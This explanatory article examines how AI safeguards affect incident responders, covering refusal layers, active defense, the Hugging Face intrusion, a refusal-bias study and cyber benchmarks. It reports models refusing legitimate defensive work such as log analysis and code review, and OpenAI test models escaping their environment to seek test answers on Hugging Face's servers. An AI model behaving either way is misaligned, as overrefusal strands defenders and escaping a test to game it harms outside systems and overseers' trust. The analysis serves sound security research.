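# When AI Models Should Help or Refuse During a Live Cyberattack

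## Incident response, active defense and how AI models refuse

Incident response is the work of detecting, investigating, containing and recovering from an attack on a computer system. Much of this work is reading logs, alerts and fragments of hostile code. Security teams now give a good part of that reading to AI models, along with some of the actions taken in response. The companies that sell access to these models also try to stop them from helping people break into computers. This can conflict with helping investigators, who handle the same commands, malware (hostile software) and exploits (code that uses a flaw in a program to break in) as intruders do. The model often has only the text of the request to judge by. A refusal occurs when the model or its safeguards decline all or part of a request, and it is called a false refusal if the request was legitimate.

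### The stages of a response

The standard US guidance comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) uses the definition of an incident in federal law, which is an occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority," the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system, or that breaks or threatens to break law or security policy. Permission is thus part of the definition. An administrator copying a database at night looks the same whether the copy is a backup or a theft.

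The 2025 guidance replaced an edition from 2012, when most incidents were narrow and responders usually finished within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months. The new edition puts preparation under three headings (Govern, Identify, Protect) and the incident under three more (Detect, Respond, Recover). The last three cover the older sequence of detecting, analyzing, containing, eradicating and recovering.

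Detection starts with far more events than people can read. Software filters them, and someone has to decide which of the remaining anomalies are hostile, since many have innocent causes. A model at this stage sorts alerts and explains why one looks worse than another.

During analysis, responders establish what happened, in what order, on which machines and through which weakness. They also search machines nobody yet suspects for indicators of compromise, which are traces such as a file or a network address that suggest an intrusion. Nelson and colleagues warn that if responders skip this search, the incident can continue elsewhere unseen. A model can read attack commands, put events on a timeline and pull out the indicators, but this work requires defenders to paste in more hostile material than at any other stage. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, reports in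 its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that hosted models' safeguards blocked this work at the company.

Containment stops the attack from spreading. Responders quarantine malware, move an infected machine to an isolated network or halt a running program. They may ask a model to draft a firewall rule or a script that cuts off a list of machines. Some team members may lack the authority to run that script. Under the NIST guidance, organizations should write down which roles can disconnect or shut down equipment, and senior leaders may keep decisions about critical services for themselves.

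During eradication, the team deletes malware, disables stolen accounts and closes the weaknesses that let the attacker in. A model can search for further copies of a backdoor, write a patch or help test whether it works. Testing a patch can require reproducing the original exploit in a laboratory, and a request for help with this looks more suspicious out of context than most defensive requests.

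During recovery, responders check that the backups carry no trace of the intruder, then restore systems from them with new passwords and tighter controls. Models help plan the order of restoration, compare configurations and write the report, and little of this work resembles an attack.

### Why attack and defense share their wording

OpenAI's policy statement *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) says that defensive and offensive work "often rely on the same underlying knowledge and techniques." Three invented but ordinary requests show how far they overlap.

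| The request | From a responder | From an intruder |
|---|---|---|
| "Explain what this command does." | The command turned up in the log of an infected server, and the analyst needs to know what it changed. | The command came from a forum, and the reader wants to know whether it is worth running. |
| "List the administrator accounts on this network and the last login for each." | One of them may be in the attacker's hands. | An account that nobody uses is a good one to steal. |
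| "Write a script that disables these forty accounts at once." | The passwords are stolen, and the accounts must close before the thief uses them. | The accounts belong to the security team. |

The left-hand column is identical for both readers, but who is asking, whose system it is and what permission exists are different. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses nearly the same test for high-risk security work: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" The request contains this information only if the person asking includes it, and that person can lie.

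Ownership is also a less reliable guide than it seems. An incident handler may be an employee, a contractor, a member of a cloud provider's team or a police officer, so many honest requests concern systems the requester doesn't own. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls detecting malicious intent in this field "very difficult" and says that screening often has to consider context such as the actor and the type of target.

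Anthropic classifies log analysis, incident response and reverse engineering malware as benign, and building malware or command and control (the channel through which an attacker directs compromised machines) as prohibited. But the log that a responder needs to analyze is full of malware and command-and-control traffic, so a filter that reacts mainly to the log's contents will mistake the benign task for a prohibited one.

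### Where a request can stop

A hosted model usually has several safeguards around it, and a refusal can come from any of them.

The innermost layer is the model's own training. Developers train a model on examples of good answers and good refusals, then refine it with ratings from people or another AI system. When the model refuses, the user sees an ordinary reply that declines to help. The Frontier Model Forum notes that this training changes the model's surface behavior but leaves its underlying capability in place, so further training can undo the change. It is also the only one of these layers that comes with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines.

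A safety classifier is a separate AI system that screens requests to the main model or its answers, and can block them regardless of what the main model would have said. Some classifiers estimate the probability that a text is harmful, while others monitor the main model's internal activity as it writes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, released in 2026, use more than one kind. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* describes a fast classifier that scans every conversation and, in the Sol and Terra versions, another that can pause an answer midway and send it to a reasoning model, which allows or withholds it.

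The provider chooses how readily a classifier blocks requests. Anthropic blocks a band of probably harmless requests, which it calls the safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It widened this margin for its Claude Fable 5 model, so a request has to look very clearly safe to pass. Anthropic accepts that the classifier will block some benign work, including incident response.

Account-level rules determine which models a customer can use and which safeguards apply. Under trusted access, providers loosen the safeguards for users whose identity and purpose they have checked. At OpenAI, approved users still get the usual safeguards unless someone turns on the reduced ones for that request.

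Monitoring looks for patterns across many requests over a longer period. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a user who sends many queries within an hour about increasingly specific exploit techniques. A responder quickly tracing an intrusion could easily produce the same pattern. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a guide for developers, suspicious traffic above a threshold can lead to a temporary loss of access. If the customer has not given each end user a separate identifier, the whole organization can lose access, so one analyst studying a malware sample could, in principle, lock out the rest of the team.

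A request succeeds only if it clears every layer, so loosening one of them may achieve very little. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), on the company's trusted access program, gives results for a set of advanced security requests that OpenAI compiled. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them with all safeguards on and 2.0% with the system-level safeguards removed. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had retrained to refuse less, completed 95.0%.

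Removing the outer filter let through about five more requests in every thousand. Nearly all the refusals came from the model's own training, and only retraining changed them. The requests involved tasks such as chaining exploits and bypassing authentication, so the results are little guide to how often a model refuses someone who is reading logs. They do suggest that the layers work largely independently. A strict classifier can also block requests that the model would have answered. OpenAI warns approved customers that they may still encounter both system-level blocks and refusals by the model, and Anthropic gives a similar warning for its *Cyber Verification Program*.

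### Active defense

Responders work mostly on their own network, but some of their measures reach further. The wider set of measures is usually called active defense. *Into the Gray Zone* (2016), a George Washington University task force report, defines it as a spectrum between passive defense and offense. Passive defense means firewalls, antivirus software and patches, which work inside the defender's network and run largely automatically.

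The milder forms of active defense include sharing information, setting up honeypots (decoy servers that attract intruders so that the defender can watch them), and hunting for and evicting intruders already inside the network. An ordinary incident response therefore already includes some active defense. Even decoys carry risks. Nelson and colleagues advise responders to consult their lawyers before steering an attacker into a monitored environment, because the attacker may use the delay to reach other systems.

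Beacons, pieces of code hidden in a sensitive file, are further along. A modest beacon alerts the owner when someone takes the file off the network. A more aggressive one reports back on other people's computers that the stolen file passes through. The task force places takedowns of botnets (networks of hijacked computers) near the far end, along with "rescue missions," in which a victim breaks into the thief's network to recover stolen data. It would allow private companies to take such measures only in close cooperation with government, and it considers rescue missions inadvisable even then.

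Hacking back is not part of the spectrum. It means entering or disrupting computers outside the victim's own network without their owners' permission. The task force insists that this is not active defense, and Carnegie Endowment's *Private Sector Cyber Defense* (2017) also excludes it. The boundary is not very clear, though. The task force separates a rescue mission from hacking back by whether the victim intends to retrieve data or do damage, yet elsewhere it lists hacking back "to retrieve or delete stolen data" as offense. Judged by who owns the machine and whether they gave permission, an unauthorized rescue mission is hacking back, and US anti-hacking law may treat it as such.

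A small change in a request to a model can turn passive defense into action against someone else's computer. "Block this address at our firewall" is passive defense. "Find out who runs the server at this address" may only require checking a public register. "Take that server offline" would mean acting against a machine that the attacker may have hijacked from an innocent company.

### Helping an attacker, refusing a defender

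Under any rule a provider adopts, its model will sometimes help an attacker and sometimes refuse a defender. Making a given classifier stricter reduces the first kind of error but increases the second. OpenAI reports that the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, and concedes that they can create friction for benign users. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes many defenders encountering high refusal rates across the leading models.

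Let p be the share of attackers among the people who send a certain request. Let H be the extra harm from helping one attacker, beyond what that person could do with other tools, and D the loss from refusing one defender. Answering does more good than harm when (1 − p) × D is greater than p × H, or equivalently, when p is less than D / (D + H). If H is 99 times D, the provider should answer only if fewer than one in a hundred people asking is an attacker. If D grows tenfold and H stays the same, the limit rises to about nine in a hundred. These numbers are made up, but they illustrate why a provider should accept more risk of helping attackers when a refusal would cause defenders a greater loss.

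A live attack raises D steeply. During an intrusion, the attacker keeps gaining privileges and reaching more machines, whereas a programmer who meets a refusal on an ordinary day can return to the problem tomorrow. Nelson and colleagues point out that an attack which is easier to see later may by then have done much more damage. The official remedies can take days. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for its defensive access tier within two days, which is slow when an intrusion is in progress. A suspension under OpenAI's monitoring rules can last seven days unless an appeal succeeds sooner.

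An intruder, however, can claim urgency as easily as a responder can. If typing "we are under attack" reliably loosened the safeguards, attackers would learn to type it, and p would rise along with D. Milner and Weinberger, who work at a security company, argue the defenders' case in *AI defenders are fighting under rules their attackers don't have*, but even they accept that a provider cannot take claims of authorization at face value. They advise defenders to find out, before an attack begins, what a model will and will not do.

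## How often models refuse defenders during attacks

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Between July 9 and July 13, 2026, an automated attacker broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. It entered through the software that processes datasets, collected credentials, and spread to several internal clusters of machines over a weekend. The company noticed the attack because a language model was already sorting its security alerts, and several of those alerts together pointed to a compromise.

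In its first disclosure, on July 16, Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. The summary of its later timeline, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), puts the figure at about 17,600 actions. Most of them failed, as Forlini reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026), but someone had to work out which ones had succeeded. An analyst spending a minute on each would need more than seven working weeks to read them all.

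Hugging Face wanted AI agents to do this reading and use it to rebuild the sequence of events, extract the indicators of compromise, list the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoy activity. The team first tried frontier models behind commercial APIs, which let a customer's software send requests to a model on the provider's machines. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large volumes of real attack commands, exploit payloads (the hostile code that an exploit delivers) and traces of command and control. In Hugging Face's view, these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker."

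The first disclosure did not name the models. Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27, and Forlini used it to identify them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which had "refused a large part of that work." The July 16 wording suggests that every request was blocked, which probably overstates the blockage a little. The word "guardrails" also leaves open whether a classifier stopped the requests or the models themselves declined. Anthropic's list of benign uses includes log analysis and incident response, so its written policy supported Hugging Face's use of the models.

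The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. Z.ai, a Beijing company, had released the model only in mid-June, according to Fortune (2026). If the attack had come in May, the team would have had to use an older model. Fortune also cites a report that places GLM-5.2 level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The attacker had split payloads into pieces and encrypted them, and the team deciphered most of these with open-weight models, particularly GLM-5.2.

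Running the model in-house also kept the credentials in the log, which the attacker had stolen, from leaving the company's systems. An investigator might prefer a local model for that reason, even if hosted models never refused anything.

Hugging Face reports that its agents analyzed the log in hours, when the work would usually take days. The disclosure doesn't say how much time the refusals wasted, from the first blocked request to the first useful answer from GLM-5.2. The delay was probably short, since Hugging Face's business is hosting open-weight models and it had the hardware to run one. A smaller company might have had no other model to turn to. In the comments under the disclosure, one reader asked whether a firm without a server full of high-end processors could do anything similar, and another replied that four small AI computers would be enough. The loss from refusing a defender,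 D in the previous section's formula, depends heavily on the defender's alternatives, and few victims have alternatives as good as Hugging Face's.

The company advises defenders to choose and vet a capable model for their own machines before an incident, but it wrote, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models." It also told the providers concerned about its experience.

On July 16 Hugging Face still did not know which model had attacked it. It suspected either a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight model without safeguards. Five days later OpenAI announced that the attacker was a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills, and they had left the test environment to look for the test answers on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI concludes in its technical report that its production guardrails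 would have detected the activity as unsafe, which implies that the models were running without them.

Hugging Face was therefore right that its attacker faced fewer restrictions than it did. But the attacker had that freedom because of a laboratory test, and an ordinary criminal cannot rent an unreleased OpenAI model with the filters off. The case is good evidence that safeguards can delay a defender, but weaker evidence of how much freedom attackers usually have.

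### OpenCode and a refused code review

A case from October 2026 offers much less evidence. Attackers broke into an older system belonging to OpenCode, which makes an open-source AI coding agent. They targeted OpenCode Console, where some users store their API keys, the passwords that let software use a paid AI account. Poireault reported in *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026) that the breach may have exposed keys for all three companies' models. OpenCode said 1.4% of Console users were affected, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenCode Breach Hits 1.4% of Console Users* (2026), but did not explain how the attackers got in. Some users found charges of hundreds of dollars on their accounts.

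After the breach, according to co-founder Dax Raad, attackers kept trying to get into the project's systems for 48 hours without a break, and the team had to keep defensive AI agents running around the clock. His account comes by way of TechCrunch and a Ukrainian summary, InternetUA's *Чергова діра в безпеці. Хакери зламали консоль OpenCode* (2026). The summary presents the episode as a sign that companies without vetted access to less restricted models increasingly struggle to defend themselves against large AI-driven attacks.

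That may well be true, but InternetUA doesn't identify any model that refused or any request that was blocked. The agents also ran for two days, so some model was evidently doing the work. As far as the account shows, OpenCode's problem was that it hadn't obtained approval in advance. This fits with Anthropic's two-day target for deciding on applications, which is as long as the whole attack lasted.

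A third account names the models and the task, though it involves a security review rather than an attack. The AI researcher Andrew Ng and a colleague had just released OpenWorker, an open-source agent for office work. Their team asked two coding agents, Claude Code running Fable 5 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, to review the security of its code. As Ng recounts in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (2026), Codex made a decent map of the possible routes of attack and then refused to go further, while Claude Code tried to switch to a less capable model. The team finished the review with two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

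Ng cannot think of any security benefit in refusing to help people find flaws in their own code. The benefit is easier to see for a provider, because OpenWorker's code is public and an attacker could download it and make an identical request. Ng also has an interest in the matter, since OpenWorker competes with the agents that refused. Still, scanning one's own code is among the most routine security tasks, and both agents refused to do it. Ng adds that some security officers have complained to him about similar refusals by closed models.

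### A study of refusals in a defense competition

None of these accounts gives a refusal rate. Measuring one means counting how many requests a model refuses from a set known to be legitimate. Campbell, Kale and colleagues did this in *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), using requests from people whose systems were under attack. Earlier attempts include Meta's CyberSecEval 2 (2024), which measures a "false refusal rate", but Campbell and colleagues point out that its test cases are synthetic, in the style of capture-the-flag contests (hacking puzzles on practice systems). They believe theirs is the first such dataset from a real, sanctioned event.

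In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams, called blue teams, keep a live network running while professional hackers, called red teams, try to break into it. The researchers, all from the AI company Scale AI, analyzed 2,390 conversations from the competition, each with one request and one answer. They evaluated three 2024 models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3.

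Campbell and colleagues treat every refusal as a false refusal because the competition was sanctioned. They count flat denials, denials with an explanation or a suggestion to consult a professional, and answers too vague for a student to act on. By this measure, the models refused 291 requests.

| Conversations | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% |
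| Llama 3.3 | 6.6% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| With attack vocabulary | 30.5% (11.2% without) |
| With a sign of authorization | 21.8% (11.6% without) |
| With both | 50.0% (28.7% with attack vocabulary alone) |

Models most often refused to help with system hardening, which means tightening a machine's settings to make it harder to break into. Few tasks are more clearly defensive. Models also refused requests containing attack vocabulary (any of eleven words, such as "exploit," "payload" or "shell") 2.72 times as often as other requests.

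The most surprising result is that models refused students who mentioned being on the blue team or in a competition more often than students who mentioned neither. Campbell and colleagues suggest that a justification may alert the model that the request is sensitive, or that the model may have learned to distrust such claims because attackers so often pretend to be security researchers. Since anyone can make these claims, they should at worst have no effect, but here they seemed to make refusal more likely. To test this, the researchers had a model rewrite requests to remove the signs of authorization and keep the technical content. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

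In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a post about the study, Campbell (2026) writes that the models appeared somewhat more willing to help when a student described damage already under way. This advantage disappeared when the request also contained attack vocabulary or a claim of authorization. This is perhaps the most relevant finding for live attacks, but neither the post nor the paper gives any numbers for it.

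The researchers also investigated what triggered refusals by training simple classifiers to predict from a request whether it would be refused. They scored the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen refused request a higher risk score than a randomly chosen answered one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used only the presence of attack vocabulary or a sign of authorization scored 0.572, while one that used embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together, scored 0.827.

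Refused requests also tended to be similar in meaning. Among the ten requests closest in meaning to a refused request, 32.7% were also refused, compared with 12.3% for an answered request. Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models have learned to avoid requests close in meaning to harmful ones, rather than simply matching words, and that these include much defensive work.

### How far the study's figures can be trusted

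The study's method of detecting refusals is a serious weakness. A program searched each of the 2,390 answers for set phrases and counted a refusal if it found any one of them, and nobody read all the answers. Some of the phrases, such as "I'm unable to," are fairly reliable signs of refusal, but others, such as "potentially malicious," "potentially dangerous" and "could be used for," can also appear in helpful answers. A helpful answer about a suspicious file may well call it potentially malicious, and good advice on hardening a server may tell the student to switch off potentially dangerous services. The two tasks with the highest refusal rates are also the two where the program could most easily mistake a helpful answer for a refusal.

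Campbell and colleagues checked the program against human judgment. Three of them read 200 answers, and the majority view was that 35% were refusals. The program flagged 50% and agreed with the readers on 80% of the answers, so about 35 of the 100 answers it flagged were not refusals, and it missed about 5 that were. If a third of the 291 refusals in the main data are also false alarms, the overall rate is closer to 8% than 12.2%. This correction is shaky because the 200 answers, though described as a random sample, cannot be typical of the full data. The program flagged half of them as refusals, compared with about one in eight in the full data. The researchers call their rates upper bounds.

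Keywords also decide which task a request belongs to, and a request that fits several categories goes into the first one on the list. Malware analysis comes first and log analysis last, so the log analysis category contains only requests that mention no malware, exploit, breach, password or firewall. If a student pasted in a log and asked about the ransomware in it, the request would count as malware analysis. The 0% refusal rate for log analysis therefore means that models don't refuse requests about harmless logs, which is consistent with safeguards blocking Hugging Face's log analysis. Hugging Face's log was full of payloads, and the study would have put most requests about it into a category with a refusal rate of 18.9% or more.

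Some of the results rest on very few conversations. The paper's text does not give group sizes, but readers can calculate some of them from the percentages. Attack vocabulary appeared in about 118 of the 2,390 conversations, and models refused about 36 of those. Only about ten conversations combined attack vocabulary with a sign of authorization, so the 50.0% in the last row of the table is five refusals out of ten. With so few conversations, the true rate could lie anywhere between roughly 19% and 81%. Campbell nonetheless singles out this combination as having the highest refusal rate in the dataset.

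Requests containing attack vocabulary were refused much more often, but the vocabulary is nearly useless for predicting refusals because the words are rare. About 255 of the 291 refusals, or seven in eight, concerned requests that contained none of the eleven words, so a classifier that looks only for those words misses them. Vocabulary can therefore account for only a small share of the refusals students received, although Campbell's post presents it as the strongest signal in the data.

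The figures also don't establish that the words themselves cause refusals. The paper's abstract compares requests containing attack vocabulary with "semantically equivalent neutral requests," but the 11.2% is the refusal rate for all the other requests in the dataset, whatever they asked for. Students who write "exploit" are probably asking for different and riskier things than students who write "firewall." An appendix describes a test meant to settle this, in which requests are rewritten without the attack vocabulary, but it reports results only for removing authorization.

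The embeddings also can't show whether models refuse requests because of how they sound or because of the risk they pose. Embeddings capture what a request asks for as well as its wording, so a request for a password-guessing tool will lie close to other requests for attack tools because it is one. Refusals would form the same clusters if a model judged each request sensibly on its risk. They would also look more predictable than they are if several members of a team sent nearly the same question.

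The evidence on authorization is somewhat better because the researchers changed the requests and resubmitted them, but the change made a difference in only about ten conversations. The main text and Campbell's post both describe the rewriting as covering refused prompts. Models do not always give the same answer twice, so when only refused requests are resubmitted, the refusal rate can fall but not rise, even if the rewriting has no effect. A fair test would also have resubmitted those requests in their original wording.

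The list of terms counted as signs of authorization was also loose. It includes "our network," "competition" and "pentest" (short for penetration test, a simulated attack with the owner's consent). It also includes "defender," which is the name of the antivirus software built into Windows. One request in the appendix asks for a tool that tries default passwords on every web application on a network, for a competition try-out. The request may have been legitimate, but the student was not defending anything at the time, and a careful human expert might have asked a question or two before answering.

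All three models date from 2024. Since then, providers have retrained their models and added new classifiers, and Anthropic has deliberately widened its safety margin, so a 2026 model might refuse the same students far more or far less often. The comparison between the three models is also uncertain. There are 2,390 answers in total, so each conversation involved only one model, and Campbell and colleagues do not explain how they divided the requests. Part of the gap between Claude's 19.5% and Llama's 6.6% could come from differences in what students asked.

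Each conversation also ends after a single answer. In practice, a student can explain what the request is for, or the model can ask whose server it is, so some of these refusals would have delayed the student by only a few seconds. Longer conversations could also go worse, as hostile material accumulates in them. Campbell and colleagues worry most about automated agents, which cannot easily rephrase a refused request and might fail silently, leaving a machine exposed while reporting the job as done. This is plausible, but they did not test any agents. At Hugging Face, people noticed the failure and changed the model.

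The most useful result would have been how refusals affected teams' performance in the competition. Campbell and colleagues write in their methods section that they computed the correlation between teams' refusal rates and their scores, but they don't report it in the results or the appendix. Without it, we can't tell whether teams that met more refusals defended their networks any worse. Those teams may have looked up the answers elsewhere.

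The data deliberately include no attackers, so the study measures how often models make the error of refusing defenders, but not how often they make the error of helping attackers. A model that answered everything would have a refusal rate of 0%, the best possible score. To judge whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too strict or Llama 3.3 too lax, we would also need to know how many malicious requests each refused. The researchers acknowledge this and call for evaluations that measure both errors.

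Even allowing for these objections, models in 2024 refused some students who were defending their own networks. They refused perhaps one request in twelve, and more often when the work involved hostile material. It remains uncertain whether stating that the work is authorized makes refusals more likely, but there is no sign in the data that it helps. That is a problem in itself, because it is the first thing an honest defender would think of adding.

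### Completion rates for models of 2026

The OpenAI figures from the previous section cover newer models. They come from an internal evaluation called the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate, in which GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of requests, the same model under Daybreak Blue (the access tier without system-level safeguards) completed 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier specialized model, completed 57.3%. Security researchers had complained to OpenAI that this earlier model kept refusing them, and by this measure it refused more than two in five requests.

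The 2.0% comes from requests for advanced offensive work, so it doesn't mean that Daybreak Blue refuses 98% of defenders. In OpenAI's published example, the user asks for a complete tool that bypasses the password prompts on a Mac and decrypts the browser's cookies, which an incident responder would rarely need. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered, and the other three configurations, including GPT-5.5-Cyber, refused.

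These figures also differ from those of Campbell and colleagues because the people asking in the student competition were legitimate, so every refusal there was an error. Nothing in the request for the Mac tool shows who is asking or whose computer it is. If a stranger sent it, most people would want the model to refuse, and 1.5% would be a good result. Refusing is an error only if the user has permission to do the work, so OpenAI limits GPT-5.6-Cyber to approved users.

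The evaluation also measures only how often a model responds, not how good the response is. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on a separate test in which models look for vulnerabilities in a codebase and write them up. OpenAI believes this is because GPT-5.6-Cyber's reports are sometimes shorter and less detailed. A defender who switches to GPT-5.6-Cyber, the less restricted model, may get fewer refusals but a poorer report.

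OpenAI recommends Daybreak Blue for most defenders, including incident responders. It acknowledges that the safeguards this tier removes "can also block legitimate defensive work," but its announcement includes no figures on how often they do so. The announcement also includes no completion rate for reading a log full of attack commands, a task Hugging Face had to finish on its own machines a month earlier.

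## What tests show about how much AI helps attackers and defenders

Whether a refusal prevents more harm than it causes depends on how much the model could have helped an attacker and how much it could have helped a defender. Researchers have put far more work into measuring help to attackers. In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, collected about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with fixed scoring), most of which measured how well a model builds exploits.

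### Single tasks

The simplest tests are short, self-contained tasks, like capture-the-flag puzzles. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, has 96 of them, covering skills such as finding vulnerabilities, reverse engineering and breaking cryptography. The easiest are at the level of a data analyst who knows little about security, and the hardest usually require at least ten years' experience. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, uses 70 of these tasks and allows five attempts at each. Only eight of the 70 are at expert level, so a model that failed all eight but solved the rest would still average 89%.

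A good score shows that a model has the skill in isolation. Every puzzle has a solution, and somebody has already picked the target and removed everything irrelevant. An intruder in a real network has to work out which of several hundred machines is worth attacking without setting off alarms. A good score is also evidence that a model can help both attackers and defenders, since analysts reverse engineer captured malware.

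Tests of this kind soon become too easy for AI models. Stanford's 2026 AI Index warned that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months," according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026).

### Exploit-development benchmarks

*ExploitGym* (2026) tests a later step in an attack. In each of its 898 tasks, the model receives an input that triggers a known bug and must turn it into a working exploit. The bugs come from ordinary applications, the Linux kernel and V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, completed 157 tasks (17%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 120 (13%). Models still had some success when the researchers switched on widely used protections.

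ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests models on 41 bugs in V8. As Epoch AI describes it, a model earns credit for each stage it completes between reaching the faulty code and taking full control. OpenAI considers this test harder than ExploitGym because more protections stay on and the model gets less information about the bug. OpenAI's specialized GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, but Sol did better on ExploitBench at the standard limit of 300 turns, and the gap narrowed at 600 turns. Rankings can therefore change with the test and the turn limit, and an attacker may run a model for more turns than the tester did.

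A high score on these benchmarks means that known bugs in a company's unpatched software have become more dangerous. It doesn't mean that the model could have found the bugs itself or reached the machine that has them. A low score isn't much reassurance to a company with many unpatched bugs, because an attacker needs only one exploit that works. If a model had an independent 17.5% chance of exploiting each bug, it would have an 85% chance of exploiting at least one of ten. Real chances aren't independent, since some bugs are much easier to exploit than others, but more unpatched bugs still give an attacker more chances to succeed.

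The testing company Irregular has tried to get closer to real conditions with *FrontierCyber*, which uses real phones, databases, hosted services and networks with their normal defenses in place. Nobody plants vulnerabilities or tells the model where to look. Irregular says many older tests rely on publicly known bugs, which makes it hard to tell whether a model is using skill or memory.

### Simulated company networks

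A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. AISI's ranges start with the attacker already on the network, so they don't test getting in from the internet.

| Range | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended company; about 20 machines and 32 steps | Claude Mythos Preview was the first to finish, in April 2026 |
| Doing Life | Small company with baseline security, including antivirus on every machine | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5 performed comparably |
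| Zero Energy | Stronger security, with no deliberately planted route | GPT-6.2 Astra finished 12 of 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11 and GPT-5.6 Sol none |

AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. Its paper *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models on this range and on a seven-step attack against an industrial control system. Performance rose by roughly the same amount each time the researchers multiplied the computing power by the same factor, and they found no plateau.

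The Zero Energy results come from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1. AISI built the range in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defense agency. Both Astra models found routes through the network that its builders had not intended. An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

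Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several limits to these numbers. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not get the same help. A setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and no security team was watching.

The lack of a security team in these tests matters most for a live attack. When AISI described its ranges in July, they also had no penalty for setting off alerts. Hugging Face's intruder attempted thousands of actions that failed, and the company caught it through its alerts. A model that succeeds on a range with no security team might do much worse against people who are changing passwords and disconnecting machines during the attack.

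GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve wins in twelve attempts were also all on one network, Zero Energy. They make it likely that its true success rate there is above 73%, but they don't show how many other networks it would defeat. The Frontier Model Forum notes that several AI companies define dangerous capability by attacks on well-protected targets. Meta's threshold, for example, mentions a fully patched corporate network that requires a second proof of identity at login. But the companies agree little on what counts as good protection, so one of them could accept AISI's result in full and still dispute whether a model had crossed its threshold.

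A model's failure on a cyber range is also weak evidence that it can't break into real systems, because many of them are easier to enter than AISI's hardest simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol never finished the Zero Energy range, but it was one of the models that broke into Hugging Face in July.

### Tests of defensive skill

Fewer benchmarks cover the work of a responder. In 2025, Meta and the security company CrowdStrike released one called CyberSOCEval, named after the security operations center (SOC), the team that watches a company's alerts. It uses multiple-choice questions about malware and about reports on attackers' methods. Larger and newer models did better, but none came close to a full score. Reasoning at length before answering also helped models less than it does in mathematics and coding.

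ExCyTIn-Bench, which Microsoft researchers published the same year, is closer to incident response. The model investigates eight simulated attacks by searching 57 tables of security logs. It has to answer 589 questions, many of which require following evidence from one log to another. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models averaged 0.249 in the basic setup, and the best scored 0.368.

Comparing 0.368 with twelve wins out of twelve doesn't show that AI is better at attack. The defensive scores come from models more than a year older than GPT-6.2 Astra, and models improved greatly at attack in that time. The tasks also end differently. An attacking model has finished when it controls the network, and it can ignore every machine it didn't need. A defender who finds four of an intruder's five backdoors hasn't removed the intruder. Neither defensive benchmark tests containment, so they cover the analysis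 stage of a response and leave out most of what follows.

The best evidence that AI helps defenders comes from finding and fixing flaws before an attack. In August, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found, in one operating system kernel, more than 400 vulnerabilities that could let a user gain extra privileges. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, said that major suppliers now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in one month (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026).

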